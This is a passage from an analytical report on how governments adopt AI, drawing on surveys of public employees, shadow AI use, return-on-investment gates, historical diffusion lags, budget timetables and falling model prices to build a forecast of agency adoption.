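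AI use rose similarly among American public employees. *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector*, by Makridis, reports Gallup polls in which 17% used AI at least a few times a year in mid-2023, 28% in mid-2024 and 43% at the end of 2025. That growth took two and a half years, a year less than the hypothetical benefits agency needed to go from first planning to full rollout of its software. Some of the later growth probably came from official tools, since the one-dollar licences began in August 2025.

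Public and private employees used AI at similar rates at the end of 2025. In the public sector, 43% used it at all and 21% used it at least several times a week, compared with 41% and 25% in the private sector. Government has more desk jobs, so a comparison of similar jobs would probably show it further behind. Still, if purchasing rules had kept public employees from using AI, the gap in frequent use should have been much larger than four percentage points.

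Managers seem to affect how often people use AI more than whether they use it at all. In public organisations that had adopted AI, Gallup found that 65% of employees with supportive managers used it frequently, against 37% of those with little support. The shares who used it at all were 88% and 78%. Managers may be more supportive in offices where AI is more useful, so support may not explain the whole difference. Still, a manager can encourage staff to use AI without a business case, and only 37% of public employees thought their organisation had a clear AI strategy.

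### Tools nobody approved

Many employers have no rule on AI use, so staff who use it before formal adoption are not always breaking one. According to the NZ Herald, 58% of the 900 members in the New Zealand union survey had not been told what information they must keep out of public AI tools. But some use does break policy or happens without the knowledge of the people who set it. This is often called shadow AI.

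Butler (2026), in *Shadow AI in government*, reports that 27% of government professionals use AI tools their organisation has not approved, compared with 34% of professionals across industries. In Canada, KPMG (2025) surveyed 349 public servants, many of them senior, and found that 48% used AI for work. Half of these users relied on publicly available tools, and another 17% combined them with tools from their employer. About a third of all respondents therefore used public tools for work, while 22% said their organisation had implemented AI.

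In Public First's *Public Sector AI Adoption Index 2026* (2026), 64% of enthusiastic AI users in workplaces with few approved tools or little support used personal logins, and 70% had used AI for work without telling their manager. Google sponsored the research and sells AI tools to governments, so it has an interest in the recommendation that governments expand access to approved tools.

Butler argues that bans hide unapproved AI use without ending it. Bans do stop some people, since 12% of the Canadian public servants who did not use AI (about 6% of everyone surveyed) said their employer prohibited it. But a ban also gives staff who keep using AI a reason to deny it, so surveys probably undercount unapproved use most where the rules are strictest.

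Staff can also keep using AI after their institution takes a tool away. The UK's Department for Business and Trade let its 1,000 Copilot licences lapse at the end of 2024. In autumn 2025, at least half of its staff reported that AI saved them an hour or more a week (Dunton, 2026, *People Survey 2025*). The survey did not ask which tools they used, so some may have been approved.

### What one employee can change

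More than 70% of the generative AI users in the Turing survey used it to write emails, and more than half used it to read or edit documents and to write reports. In every profession, they used it least for working directly with the public. For the common tasks, the employee usually already has the text, checks the result and passes on a document that looks like any other, so nobody else has to change how they work.

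A caseworker at the hypothetical benefits agency could use a free chatbot to reword a letter or explain a published rule. Summarising a claimant's medical file is just as easy technically, but it would mean sending private records to an outside company. Bigger changes need other people's agreement:

| Change | What the caseworker cannot supply |
|---|---|
| AI enters information in the claim record | A connection to the case system and a security approval |
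| AI decides simple claims | Legal authority, and a way to explain and appeal each decision |
| The office handles more claims with the same staff | New targets and a new division of work |
| AI checks claims against hospital or tax records | Agreements to share data, in formats that match |

*What opportunities does AI present for the civil service?* (Bowie, 2026) describes a British pilot that stalled. Anthony Finkelstein, a former government chief scientific adviser for national security, wrote that using the tool live would have required changing several connected systems. Nobody could say with confidence what the changes would break or who was responsible for the risk. Heloise Dunlop, a researcher at the Institute for Government, raises a legal difficulty. Ministers must be able to explain how officials reached a decision, which is harder when generative AI has contributed.

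Even for summarising, staff sometimes need a tool that their institution provides. Britain's Ministry of Justice built a secure tool that transcribes probation officers' meetings with offenders. Officers used it for more than 150,000 meetings between October 2025 and February 2026, saving over 25,000 hours, or about ten minutes a meeting. They could have recorded these meetings with a phone app, but the conversations would have left the ministry's control.

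Faster drafting may also do little for the public. If a disability claim takes 60 days mostly because a hospital is slow to send records, saving the caseworker two hours barely shortens the wait. So although formal approvals are a poor guide to when staff start drafting faster, they are much better for predicting when claims will be decided sooner.

### More productive, but with the same targets

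In the Turing survey, 79% of users said AI had improved their productivity, but only 29% said it had increased what was expected of them. Much of the 29% comes from South Africa, where more than half of users reported higher expectations, compared with fewer than 20% in each of the other regions.

The researchers worry that employers will absorb the time AI saves by demanding more work. An official judging a business case might instead worry if managers have not raised their expectations, because they have then probably not built the savings into targets or budgets, and the realisation share could be low. The answers cannot show whether it is low, because staff may produce more or better work without being asked.

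The time savings may also be smaller across a whole workforce than in trials. The 26 minutes a day reported in the government's Copilot trial would come to more than two hours a week. In the *Civil Service People Survey 2025* (2026), which 343,961 British civil servants answered, 27% of staff in the median organisation said AI saved them an hour or more a week. At the Department for Work and Pensions, where all staff had the free version of Copilot, 22% said so.

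Private employers have had similar results. In May 2026, Gallup found that two-thirds of American employees thought AI had improved their productivity. Only 14% of employees in organisations that had implemented AI strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done there. "Strongly agree" is a high bar, but the contrast would make sense if most people use AI to speed up existing tasks.

### Whether unofficial use speeds up approval

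Unofficial use can help a formal purchase. Staff who already rely on AI will ask for a better and safer version, and they can show their managers what it does, much as hospital staff did with the software that became VistA. In the Turing survey, 77% of supervisors had used generative AI, compared with 62% of other staff, so the people who write purchase requests often know the tools. Security officials also have more reason to approve an official tool if they think staff will otherwise paste records into a public one.

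But unofficial use can also weaken the business case. Bowie quotes a senior British official, under a changed name, who argued that free tools do largely the same job as Copilot and that many civil servants use ChatGPT on their own phones anyway. The benefits agency's $300,000 tool saved time worth $1.15 million a year. If 500 of the 1,000 caseworkers already save 20 minutes a week with free chatbots, worth about $383,000 a year, the official tool adds only $767,000. The realisation share it needs to break even then rises from 26% to 39%.

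Unofficial use also has costs, which the official tool might remove. If the 500 caseworkers create a 2% yearly chance of a data breach that would cost $5 million, the expected cost is $100,000 a year. Subtracting that from the price of the licences lowers the break-even share back to 26%.

An analyst can make either adjustment only if they know about the 500 caseworkers, who have good reason not to mention their AI use. If they stay quiet, a pilot will compare staff who have the official tool with colleagues who seem to have no AI but are using chatbots on their phones. The tool will look less useful than it is, and the calculation will leave out the breach risk. Agencies could reduce this problem by running anonymous surveys before a pilot or promising not to punish staff who admit to using AI.

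None of the surveys described here followed the same organisations over time, so they can't show which effect is stronger. Researchers would need to measure unofficial use in a group of agencies, then check whether those with the most unofficial use bought official tools sooner. They would also have to account for the kind of work each agency does, since an office where many people write reports will probably have both more unofficial use and a stronger case for buying.

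## What the cases share and where they differ

The table compares the seven cases. It lists veterans' hospitals separately from other American hospitals because the two groups faced different approval requirements. It leaves out staff who use free chatbots at work, since nobody had to approve a purchase.

| Case | Gate | Who paid | Who gained | How measurable the gain was | What unlocked adoption | Time from first use to wide use |
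|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans' hospitals' own records | Headquarters' ban on local computers | Veterans Administration (VA) | VA and its patients | Hard to predict, visible in daily use | Doctors' resistance, then an order in 1982 | 7 years to reach every hospital |
| Other US hospitals' records | Each hospital's own business case | Hospital | Hospital, insurers, patients | Clear for the hospital, hard to price for others | Federal payments from 2011 | 9 years to go from 9% to 96% of hospitals |
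| Cloud computing in US agencies | Projected return; separate security approval | Agency | Mostly the same agency | Savings data for 77 of 488 investments | A default rule, with little effect | Unfinished: about 10% of technology spending after 14 years |
| Technology Modernization Fund | Business case and repayment | Fund, then agency | Agency, other agencies, public | Savings mostly still to come | Easier repayment and more money in 2021 | 68 projects in 7 years |
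| Fraud and overpayment checks | Forecast of money saved | Central budgets | The same budgets | Good for recovered money, weaker for prevented losses | Earmarked money (UK); an order and free access (US) | US payment checks: 4% to 99% of programmes in a year |
| Copilot in the UK | Trial and evaluation | Department | Staff, perhaps the public | Time estimated, output unmeasured | User surveys and a low price | About 3 years from early licences to half a million health staff |
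| One-dollar AI licences | Security approval and contract rules | Mostly suppliers | Staff, agencies, suppliers | Discounts counted, output unmeasured | A price near zero | 9 months to give 3.4 million staff access |

The figures for other US hospitals come from *Adoption of Electronic Health Records (EHRs) in China*, which compares China with the US, and they depend on what counts as a record system. Under the definition in *Pre-pandemic assessment*, 81% of urban and 83% of rural US hospitals had basic electronic records in 2019, so the 96% reported for 2017 is a generous count.

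Careful measurement seldom led to wide adoption. The clearest exception is the US Treasury's check of payments against death records, which Congress made permanent after a successful pilot. More often, adoption spread after a change in who paid or an order from a senior official. The Copilot rollouts did follow evidence, but most of it was users' guesses about how much time they had saved.

Keeping the benefit of its own spending helps an agency adopt a technology, but doesn't ensure that it does so quickly. The VA in the 1980s and the agencies moving to the cloud could both expect to keep most of that benefit. Yet the VA moved much faster, perhaps because the other agencies already had working servers and could put off the change at little immediate cost.

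The rows count different things, so the apparent speedup in the last column isn't reliable evidence that technology is spreading faster. The VA row counts hospitals with computers running, while the AI rows count people who are allowed to use a program, and neither count shows embedded adoption.

### How good the evidence of delay is

Only the hospital subsidy has a proper comparison group. The University of Michigan study is good evidence that a buyer's return test can hold back a technology for about a decade. But the hospitals were calculating their own returns rather than following a government rule, so the estimate is most relevant to an agency whose AI system would mainly help other agencies or the public.

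Chinese hospitals provide a second comparison. Their adoption rose from 18.6% in 2007 to 85.3% in 2018, or about 6.1 points a year, compared with 9.6 points a year in the United States from 2008 to 2017. They reached that level without the American payments, which fits the view that the payments mainly changed when hospitals adopted. The comparison is loose because the Chinese government was also pressing hospitals to computerise, and the two surveys sampled hospitals differently.

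The cloud policy and the one-dollar licences each lowered a barrier for every agency at once, so analysts can compare outcomes before and after the change but have no group of agencies that kept the old terms. Cloud spending barely changed, while access to AI spread within months. That difference could be due to the technologies as easily as to the barriers, because moving a database takes far more work than opening a chatbot. At the Technology Modernization Fund, the number of new projects did not consistently follow the repayment terms.

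The rest of the evidence is descriptive. British auditors could trace counter-fraud money to an official forecast of savings, which is firm evidence about where the money went but not about the speed of adoption. The history of the VA's early system comes largely from one of its programmers. The Copilot evaluations assessed the tool but not how long a department would have waited for it under a stricter rule.

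Researchers could better test whether paperwork delays purchases by comparing similar purchases across agencies. OMB lets each agency set its own cut-off for "major" investments, so a $5 million purchase might need a full business case at one agency but only a short description at another. If the purchases that needed a full business case took much longer, the paperwork would be the likely cause, unless agencies had chosen their cut-offs to suit purchases they already wanted.

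### Other explanations for slow adoption

In 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, studied AI in government. Its *Implementation challenges that hinder the strategic use of AI in government* finds five barriers across all functions of government: scarce skills, poor access to data, too little practical guidance, aversion to risk, and difficulty showing results and a return on investment. Restrictive laws, high or uncertain costs and old computer systems matter more in some functions than in others.

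The study does not rank these barriers by how much delay they cause, and the surveys it cites can't be used to do so either. When the software company SAS asked British officials what held AI back, 67% named cost and budgets, 63% a lack of skills and 57% old systems (officials could evidently give several answers). These percentages don't measure delay, and a barrier that few officials name might delay adoption much longer than one that nearly all of them name.

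Funding rules are also a partial cause of some of these barriers. British rules favoured new programmes over the upkeep of old systems, which helps explain why so many old systems survive. Judging each project separately can also block the first of a series. At one government's AI lab, which the OECD did not name, officials said in interviews that the first few deployments took three weeks each, while later ones reuse the same cloud set-up and take 30 minutes. If the first project had to cover the whole cost of the set-up, it might fail a return test, and the later projects would not follow.

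At the same lab, AI itself may be only a small part of the cost. The lab pays about €3,500 a month for AI cloud services and has a budget of around €17.5 million, most of it for staff. If that budget is yearly, the AI services account for about 0.2% of it. A one-dollar licence would hardly change the cost of a lab like this.

Access to data is a stronger rival explanation when AI has to work with a government's own records. According to the OECD, officials may wait months for approval to share data with another agency. *Responsible AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (Nikiforova, Lnenicka and colleagues, 2025) lists 13 data-related challenges, drawn from 43 studies and the comments of 21 experts. The search was for studies that mentioned data or information, so the list can't show that data matter more than money. But some of these problems, such as incompatible systems in separate agencies,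 need several bodies to change at once, and an agency might struggle to justify its share of that work from its own benefits alone.

The effects of law and public trust are harder to estimate. The OECD reports that procurement officials are often unsure whether they may use AI to choose suppliers, and fear legal challenges from losing bidders. Governments have also overreacted after chatbots gave the public wrong information. In a Deloitte survey that the OECD cites, 63% of public sector leaders thought generative AI would erode trust in institutions, but this measures leaders' expectations, not the public's trust. Individual staff use AI despite such doubts. In a survey by Esnaashari and colleagues, more than half of public workers said they had too little guidance, yet 74% of the sample had used some form of AI at work.

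### The case for blaming training

*The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (Gomes, 2026) argues that the main obstacle is a lack of training. Gomes ran two offices in the government of Brazil's Federal District, one handling disciplinary cases in the health department and the other checking spending in the economic development department. Free chatbots were already available, and he wanted to know why staff were not using them to work faster. Staff took a 20-hour course and built customised assistants loaded with the relevant laws.

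| Office | Measure | Year before | First year with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health department | Average days to process a case | 17.9 | 14.7 |
| Economic development department | Average days to process a case | 34 | 17 |
| Economic development department | Technical reports issued | 66 | 122 |

These figures come from the government's own case system, so they are better than users' estimates of minutes saved. They are much weaker as evidence of what caused the results. Gomes devised the method, taught the course, managed both offices and signed the report on the first office. He acknowledges that he took charge of each office as the training began and that the offices reorganised their paperwork at the same time. There was no comparison office. He argues that a fluke would be unlikely to happen twice, but his arrival as manager could explain the results in both offices.

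Many public employees use AI even though their organisations have not adopted it. Gomes's explanation could still be right if people can teach themselves to draft emails but need help to change how an office handles its cases. At $50 an hour, a 20-hour training course costs $1,000 a person, more than three times the $300 licence in the benefits agency example. An ROI gate that considers only the price of the software misses most of the combined cost.

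### Private firms struggle to show returns too

If government rules caused most of the delay, private firms should be far ahead of government agencies. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that 25.0% of American business establishments used AI in the latest Census Bureau figures, 2.3 percentage points more than firms had predicted six months earlier. More than 60% of computing and publishing firms used it.

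Large firms are a better comparison for a government department than the average business. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) charts AI use by firm size from the same survey. In October, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 23.3% of those with one to four. Long trends are unreliable because in November 2025 the bureau switched from asking about AI used to produce goods or services to asking about AI used in any business function. Since 19 October 2026 it has asked about "Super Intelligence", with a note that this was formerly called AI.

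Comparing employees avoids some of these problems, and Makridis found that public and private staff used AI at similar rates. The gap was much wider when Gallup asked about employers, with 53% of private-sector employees saying their organisation had a clear AI strategy, compared with 37% in the public sector. AI use also varies more between industries than between the two sectors, with 40% of finance employees using it frequently, compared with 19% in retail.

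Firms find it hard to turn AI use into profit. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people for the consulting firm McKinsey in May and June. Only 37% reported any effect on their organisation's operating profit, about the same as a year earlier, though 80% said AI had made them more productive. About 6% credited AI with at least 5% of operating profit and called its impact significant. Their organisations were more likely to have redesigned work around AI.

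*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of firms used AI. That is higher than the Census Bureau's figure, partly because the survey asked a different question of a different mix of firms. Nine in ten executives reported that AI had no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. On average, executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three, close to the British Treasury's benchmark of a 1.5% net saving for departments. The survey dates from early 2026 at the latest, so it provides little evidence about the newest tools.

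Firms differ from government mainly in their willingness to spend more on AI without proof of a return. Most respondents to the McKinsey survey expected their organisations to invest more in AI over the next year, but only 37% reported any effect on profit, so some must plan to spend more without having seen one. About 20% said operating costs had limited their use of AI, so firms do restrict it because of cost, but often after they have started spending.

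Hospitals can be compared by type of owner within one industry. *Pre-pandemic assessment* reports that 93% of nonprofit hospitals had basic electronic records in 2019, compared with 73% of government hospitals and 60% of for-profit ones. Adoption varied about as much by size as by ownership, at 95% among hospitals with at least 400 beds and 73% among those with fewer than 100. Some of the difference between owners may therefore come from the kinds of hospital they run.

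On this evidence, little of the lag in staff use is specific to government. Governments do seem slower to make formal decisions, such as adopting a strategy, committing money and approving a system for sensitive records. Firms share most of governments' difficulty in proving a return, although the Deloitte survey found that government leaders were more likely than those in other sectors to struggle to measure the effects of generative AI.

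### The defence of gates as filters

Delaying a bad project does no harm. The OECD cites some estimates that more than 80% of AI projects fail, twice the rate of other technology projects.

Suppose officials receive 100 AI proposals costing £1 million each. Twenty would work, and each of those would produce £1 million of benefits a year for four years, until the technology goes out of date. The other 80 would produce nothing. The result depends on how well the gate tells good proposals from bad ones, and on how long it takes:

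| Rule | Good projects funded | Bad projects funded | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund everything | 20 | 80 | −£20 million |
| Approve 75% of good projects and 25% of bad ones, with no delay | 15 | 20 | +£25 million |
| The same, with a one-year delay | 15 | 20 | +£10 million |
| Approve 35% of each, with no delay | 7 | 28 | −£7 million |

A fairly accurate gate is worth having even if it delays projects by a year. With a two-year delay it would lose £5 million, because the good projects would have only two useful years left. A gate that picks projects no better than chance loses money however fast it is. The example assumes each project is funded in full or not at all, and a cheap trial that stopped the bad ones early would do better than any of these rules.

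The cases give some reason to doubt the accuracy of real gates, because Robodebt, the VA's replacement records system and the modernisation fund's disappointing projects all won approval. But the cases leave out the proposals officials turned down. When a gate stops a bad purchase, there is no failed project for an auditor to find, so a record of approved projects makes gates look worse than they are.

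The main objection to gates is that they test what officials can count. The hospital subsidy had this problem even though it was meant to speed up adoption. *The digital divide among U.S. Hospitals* reports criticism that it became a "check the box" programme. Hospitals had to meet requirements such as collecting data, adopting secure email and tracking how many messages they sent, but they did not have to show that patients did better. The payments helped spread basic functions but did much less for advanced ones, such as ordering tests and drugs by computer.

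Only 8% of British AI projects show measurable benefits and 16% show forecast costs, according to UK technology department figures that the OECD cites. A return-on-investment rule that required both would reject at least 92% of them, including any good ones whose benefits nobody had measured. Since the projects exist, many of them probably never faced such a rule, unless the figures mostly reflect poor record-keeping.

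Officials could meet part of the objection by counting more than money. A Peruvian AI system cut drafting time for domestic violence protection orders from three hours to 40 seconds. After Hurricane Ian in 2022, AI allowed staff at the US emergency agency to check 77,000 buildings for damage instead of over a million. Neither result is a cashable saving in itself, but both are easy to measure and matter to the public. Fairness and deterrence would still be hard to measure.

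### Which gates delay, which steer and which people bypass

Return-on-investment tests probably cause the longest delays when a purchase is large, the buyer needs new money and much of the benefit goes to others. Hospital records met all three conditions, and so would an AI system that let benefits agencies and hospitals share medical evidence. For smaller purchases that mainly help the buyer, the cases contain no good evidence that the test itself, rather than security approval or the work of replacing old systems, caused a long delay.

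Return-on-investment rules influence which projects get funded when projects compete for the same money and only some have benefits that a budget office accepts. British counter-fraud work is the clearest example. The mix of projects in the American modernisation fund seems to have shifted in a similar way when repayment became easier.

People bypass gates when a tool is free, costs too little to need a business case, or looks like something they are already allowed to buy, as when VA programmers ordered "word processors". AI agents that write software could give people another way to bypass them. In the survey by Tinkoff and colleagues, 32% of respondents said their organisations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it themselves with these agents. The share was 17% among the 71 respondents from the public and social sector. A public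 office that builds its own tool may avoid the business case for a purchase, but it still needs security approval before the tool can handle claimants' records.

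## Turning the evidence into a forecast of AI adoption

Forecasters disagree about how fast institutions will adopt AI, even when they agree about what AI systems will be able to do. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for slow adoption in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which compares AI to electricity and the internet. They divide progress into four stages: researchers invent methods, companies build products from them, people learn to use the products, and institutions adapt their organisation, rules and laws. They argue that each stage has its own limits on how fast it can go, and that better models do little to speed up the last two.

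In a later post in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they argue that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but almost a year after ChatGPT gained its "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of users used them on a given day. They think instant access probably speeds up diffusion only slightly, because it removes just one of many steps. American air traffic controllers still work with mid-twentieth-century technology, even though its drawbacks are obvious. According to slides from a World Bank talk by Narayanan, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working time.

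The AI Futures Project, known for a scenario in which AI soon automates AI research, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that AI is so general, and so much like a human assistant, that people can fit it into their work with almost no effort. Hospitals were slow to adopt specialised tools for predicting sepsis, but doctors took up ChatGPT quickly, and 76% of those in one study used it for clinical decisions. Generative AI also reached 40% of American adults within two years, while personal computers reached 20% within three. Narayanan and Kapoor call that comparison unfair because computers were expensive and the figures ignore hours of use. The AI Futures Project answers that a low price may well be the only reason AI spreads faster, but it will still have spread faster.

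The surveys of public employees support the fast view on whether people use AI at all, but not the group's figure for frequent use. The group cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week, but Gallup later found 21%. The group also expects the most aggressive adopters to set the pace for everyone. That makes sense for law firms, which can lose clients to a faster rival, and for armed forces, but less sense for an agency that pays disability benefits, because claimants have nowhere else to go.

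### What divides the two sides

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, treats how fast AI will spread as one of three questions that divide forecasters. Some expect that AI systems far more capable than today's will adapt to each office and solve their own deployment problems. Others expect regulation, liability, reorganisation and public opposition to slow adoption however capable the systems are.

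Sarma and colleagues find the evidence mixed. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, but experienced programmers in a controlled trial took 19% longer with early-2025 AI tools, even though they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Current adoption figures may not resolve this, because weak economic effects today are consistent with both a technology that spreads slowly and the early years of one that later transforms the economy.

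The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. In July 2026 Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, said that the slow framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as AI systems that improve themselves. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, still expect human and organisational change to limit the pace more than capabilities do. So a forecast based on institutional delays is reasonable for the next few years if no such discontinuity occurs. A forecaster who gives a discontinuity a 20% chance should forecast that case separately instead of shortening every lag by a fifth.

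### What the historical averages measure

The most cited base rate comes from *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010), which studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and they adopted newer technologies faster. A draft by Comin and Hobijn (2008) had put the average at 47 years. *How do new technologies diffuse*, a World Intellectual Property Organization working paper, extended the list to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average of 41 years.

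The average lags of 41 and 45 years measure the time from a technology's invention to its arrival in a country, and many of the countries are poor. Generative AI arrived in the United States as soon as American companies released it, so its lag there is close to zero by this measure. The averages don't directly estimate how long a technology takes to spread among agencies within one country, so it would be a mistake to add them to the date of an AI breakthrough.

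The way economists estimate the lags is more useful. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) fits each country's use of a technology to a shared curve that can move in two directions:

y(t) = a + f(t − D)

Here y measures how much the country uses the technology at time t, f is the curve common to all countries, D is the adoption lag and a is the intensity of use. A larger D moves the curve to the right, so use starts later. A smaller a lowers the whole curve, so use stays lower even after the technology has arrived. On average, developing economies use technologies 53% as intensively as advanced ones, according to *How do new technologies diffuse*. Similarly, a government can give everyone an AI licence on the same day and still have little AI in its procedures, which is a reason to forecast access, use and embedded adoption separately.

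The earlier cases are a better guide to the spread within a country, with lags ranging from seven years for computers in veterans' hospitals to more than 14 for the cloud.

### Splitting the lag into stages

Under the normal procedure, an agency that hears of a useful AI system runs a trial, evaluates the results, waits for a budget round, waits for the money and then installs the system. If the evaluation finishes at a random point in the year, the next round opens six months later on average. With the 18-month budget lead, new money arrives about 24 months after the evaluation, with a range of 18 to 30 months. Officials who submit their request just before the September deadline can shorten the wait to about 13 months.

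The table adds the other stages. The six-month trial and 12-month rollout are assumptions for an ordinary system, and the eight months for evaluation are typical of the British Copilot trials.

| Stage | Months, with new money from Congress | Months, within an existing budget |
|---|---|---|
| Trial | 6 | 6 |
| Evaluation | 8 | 8 |
| Wait for a budget round | 6 | 0 |
| Budget lead | 18 | 0 |
| Rollout | 12 | 12 |
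| Total | 50 | 26 |

The return test accounts for only the 14 months of trial and evaluation. The 24 months in the middle would remain even if the government abolished every business case, because Congress would still vote money once a year. Since funding rounds open every 12 months, a 14-month test delays the money by either one year (a five-in-six chance) or two years (a one-in-six chance). The average delay is 14 months.

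The table leaves out security approval, which is assumed to run alongside the trial and evaluation. The rollout figure is the least certain, as the VA's new records system shows.

### Repeated chances

An agency that fails to win funding can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the share of agencies that have succeeded after n rounds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

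because (1 − p)ⁿ is the share that has failed every time. With p = 0.3, the share is 30% after one yearly round, 51% after two and 66% after three. With four independent chances in a single year, it reaches 76% in that year.

A federal agency might have four chances if it can use the ordinary budget, the Technology Modernization Fund, spare money in a software budget and a supplier's promotional offer. Frequent rounds matter more than a fast process within each round. If rounds are T months apart, the average time until an attempt succeeds is

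T/2 + T × (1 − p)/p

The first term is the wait for the first round, and the second is the time lost to failures. With p = 0.3, the total is 34 months for yearly rounds and 8.5 months for quarterly ones. Moving from yearly to quarterly rounds therefore saves 25.5 months, more than eliminating the 18-month lead would.

In reality the chances aren't independent. An agency with poor data or no technical staff will probably fail by all four routes for the same reason. Suppose half the agencies succeed 60% of the time and the other half never succeed. The average chance in the first round is still 30%, but the later rounds look very different:

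| Rounds | Every agency has a 30% chance | Half have a 60% chance, half have none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 42% |
| 3 | 66% | 47% |
| 4 | 76% | 49% |

A forecaster can't tell which column applies until the second round, when adoption slows sharply if many agencies have no chance of passing. Federal AI contracts look more like the second column, since only about 0.6% of agencies without an AI contract signed their first each year between 2024 and 2026. Contract counts miss the one-dollar licences, but they are still a reason not to apply one pass rate to every agency.

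The hospital figures give some idea of a realistic p. Adoption rose from 9% to 96% in nine years, which implies that about 29% of the remaining hospitals adopted each year on average. Before the federal payments, adoption among eligible hospitals rose by 3.2 percentage points a year, which implies a p below 4%. After three rounds, a p of 4% gives 12% adoption and a p of 30% gives 66%. No plausible change in the length of the trial or the evaluation makes that much difference, so a forecaster should spend more effort estimating p than estimating the lag.

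### When one decision changes everyone's odds

The formula also assumes that each agency's success is independent of the others'. A central rule change breaks this assumption because it changes the odds for every agency at once. For example, access to the Treasury's payment checks jumped from 4% to 99% of programmes in fiscal 2026 after an order from the president. The repeated-gate model could produce that jump only if p were about 0.99.

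Suppose none of 100 agencies uses AI, and each year every agency that hasn't adopted it has a 30% chance of doing so. If the chances are independent, the number that adopt it in the first year will fall between 21 and 39 about 95% of the time. Suppose there is also a 20% chance each year of an order that raises adoption to 95%. After three years, there is a 49% chance that the order has come and adoption is about 95%, and a 51% chance that it hasn't and adoption is about 66%. The average is 80%, but adoption almost certainly won't be 80% in either case. A forecaster should report both outcomes and the chance of an order, because the average leaves out the main source of uncertainty.

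An order can also reduce adoption, as one did for federal use of Claude in February 2026. Orders raise access more reliably than they raise the other two levels. For example, GenAI.mil was used lightly in its first months.

### Falling prices

The strongest argument that AI will break the historical pattern is its falling price. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. In January 2025, it cost about 30 cents a question to score 75% on a test of PhD-level science. Under 18 months later, it cost four hundredths of a cent, a 725-fold drop in less than the lead time for one federal budget. The price of a given level of performance falls 75-fold a year when that level is new, but only 4.7-fold a year after two years. The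 full report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026), uses five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, which are quite different from government tasks such as processing benefit claims.

An agency's bill will probably fall much more slowly. Epoch AI follows the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score, and an agency gets that price only if it keeps switching. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, instead measured list prices across the whole market, adjusted for capability, from January 2025 to July 2026. The results differ enormously depending on what the buyer does:

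| What the price series follows | Yearly fall | Cost after 18 months of work that costs $1 million today |
|---|---|---|
| The same models throughout | About 7% | $900,000 |
| All models on sale, adjusted for capability | About 40% | $465,000 |
| The cheapest model with a given score | About 92% | $21,000 |

The first two rows are from Zhu, and the last is Epoch AI's estimate. Zhu's 40% is uncertain, with a range of roughly 10% to 59%, and the adjusted price did not fall between January and July 2026. Zhu also found no clear fall in the price per completed task, though the data covered too few of Epoch AI's models to test Epoch AI's estimate. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a fixed level of performance fell five- to tenfold a year, a rate between Zhu's and Epoch AI's, while the cost of running the newest models rose three- to eighteenfold a year. An agency that always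 wants the best model may therefore pay more each year.

Agencies with percentage discounts on ChatGPT and Claude will get any price cuts the supplier makes, but switching to another company's cheaper model may require a new security approval. The budget process makes this worse because officials have to choose a row of the table when they write the request, 18 months in advance.

Cheaper models also don't reduce the cost of staff time. Suppose an agent's work on a claim costs $5 and a caseworker, who costs $50 an hour, spends 15 minutes checking it. The total is $17.50. If the price of the AI falls 13-fold, the total falls only to $12.88, or by 26%. After that, the agency saves money mainly by checking less, and a lower price isn't evidence that checking less is safe.

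Rapidly falling prices can delay a purchase. If a system costs $10 million today and $4 million next year, and would bring in $3 million of benefits during that year, waiting leaves the agency $3 million better off. This applies only when the AI itself is most of the cost. For the larger projects in earlier cases, staff, data and installation cost far more than the AI, and they don't get cheaper while officials wait.

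Lower prices probably speed adoption most by letting agencies buy a tool from an existing budget instead of waiting for new money from Congress, which moves the purchase from the 50-month column to the 26-month one. This speeds adoption more than any improvement in the ratio of benefits to costs, and it applies much more to subscriptions than to systems that need rebuilt databases.

### Trials that outlast the model

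Under the timetable above, money for a rollout arrives 38 months after the trial begins. The model in the trial will be several generations old by then, which can help or hurt adoption, depending on how officials treat old evidence.

If officials treat a trial result as a minimum for later versions, which are usually better, a tool that narrowly failed may pass the following year. Suppose the chance of success rises from 30% in the first round to 45% in the second and 60% in the third. Adoption after three rounds is then 85%, compared with 66% if the chance stays at 30%. But if officials require a new trial for each version, and suppliers release one every six months, a 14-month trial will always end after the tested version has been replaced, so the agency will either buy on old evidence or never buy.

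Evaluators could test the procedure rather than the model, using measures that will still be relevant when the software changes, such as how long claims take and how many decisions tribunals overturn. An agency that collects these figures continuously could compare a new version of the software with the old one in weeks, which would shorten the evaluation stage more than a shorter pilot would.

### Agents that do whole tasks

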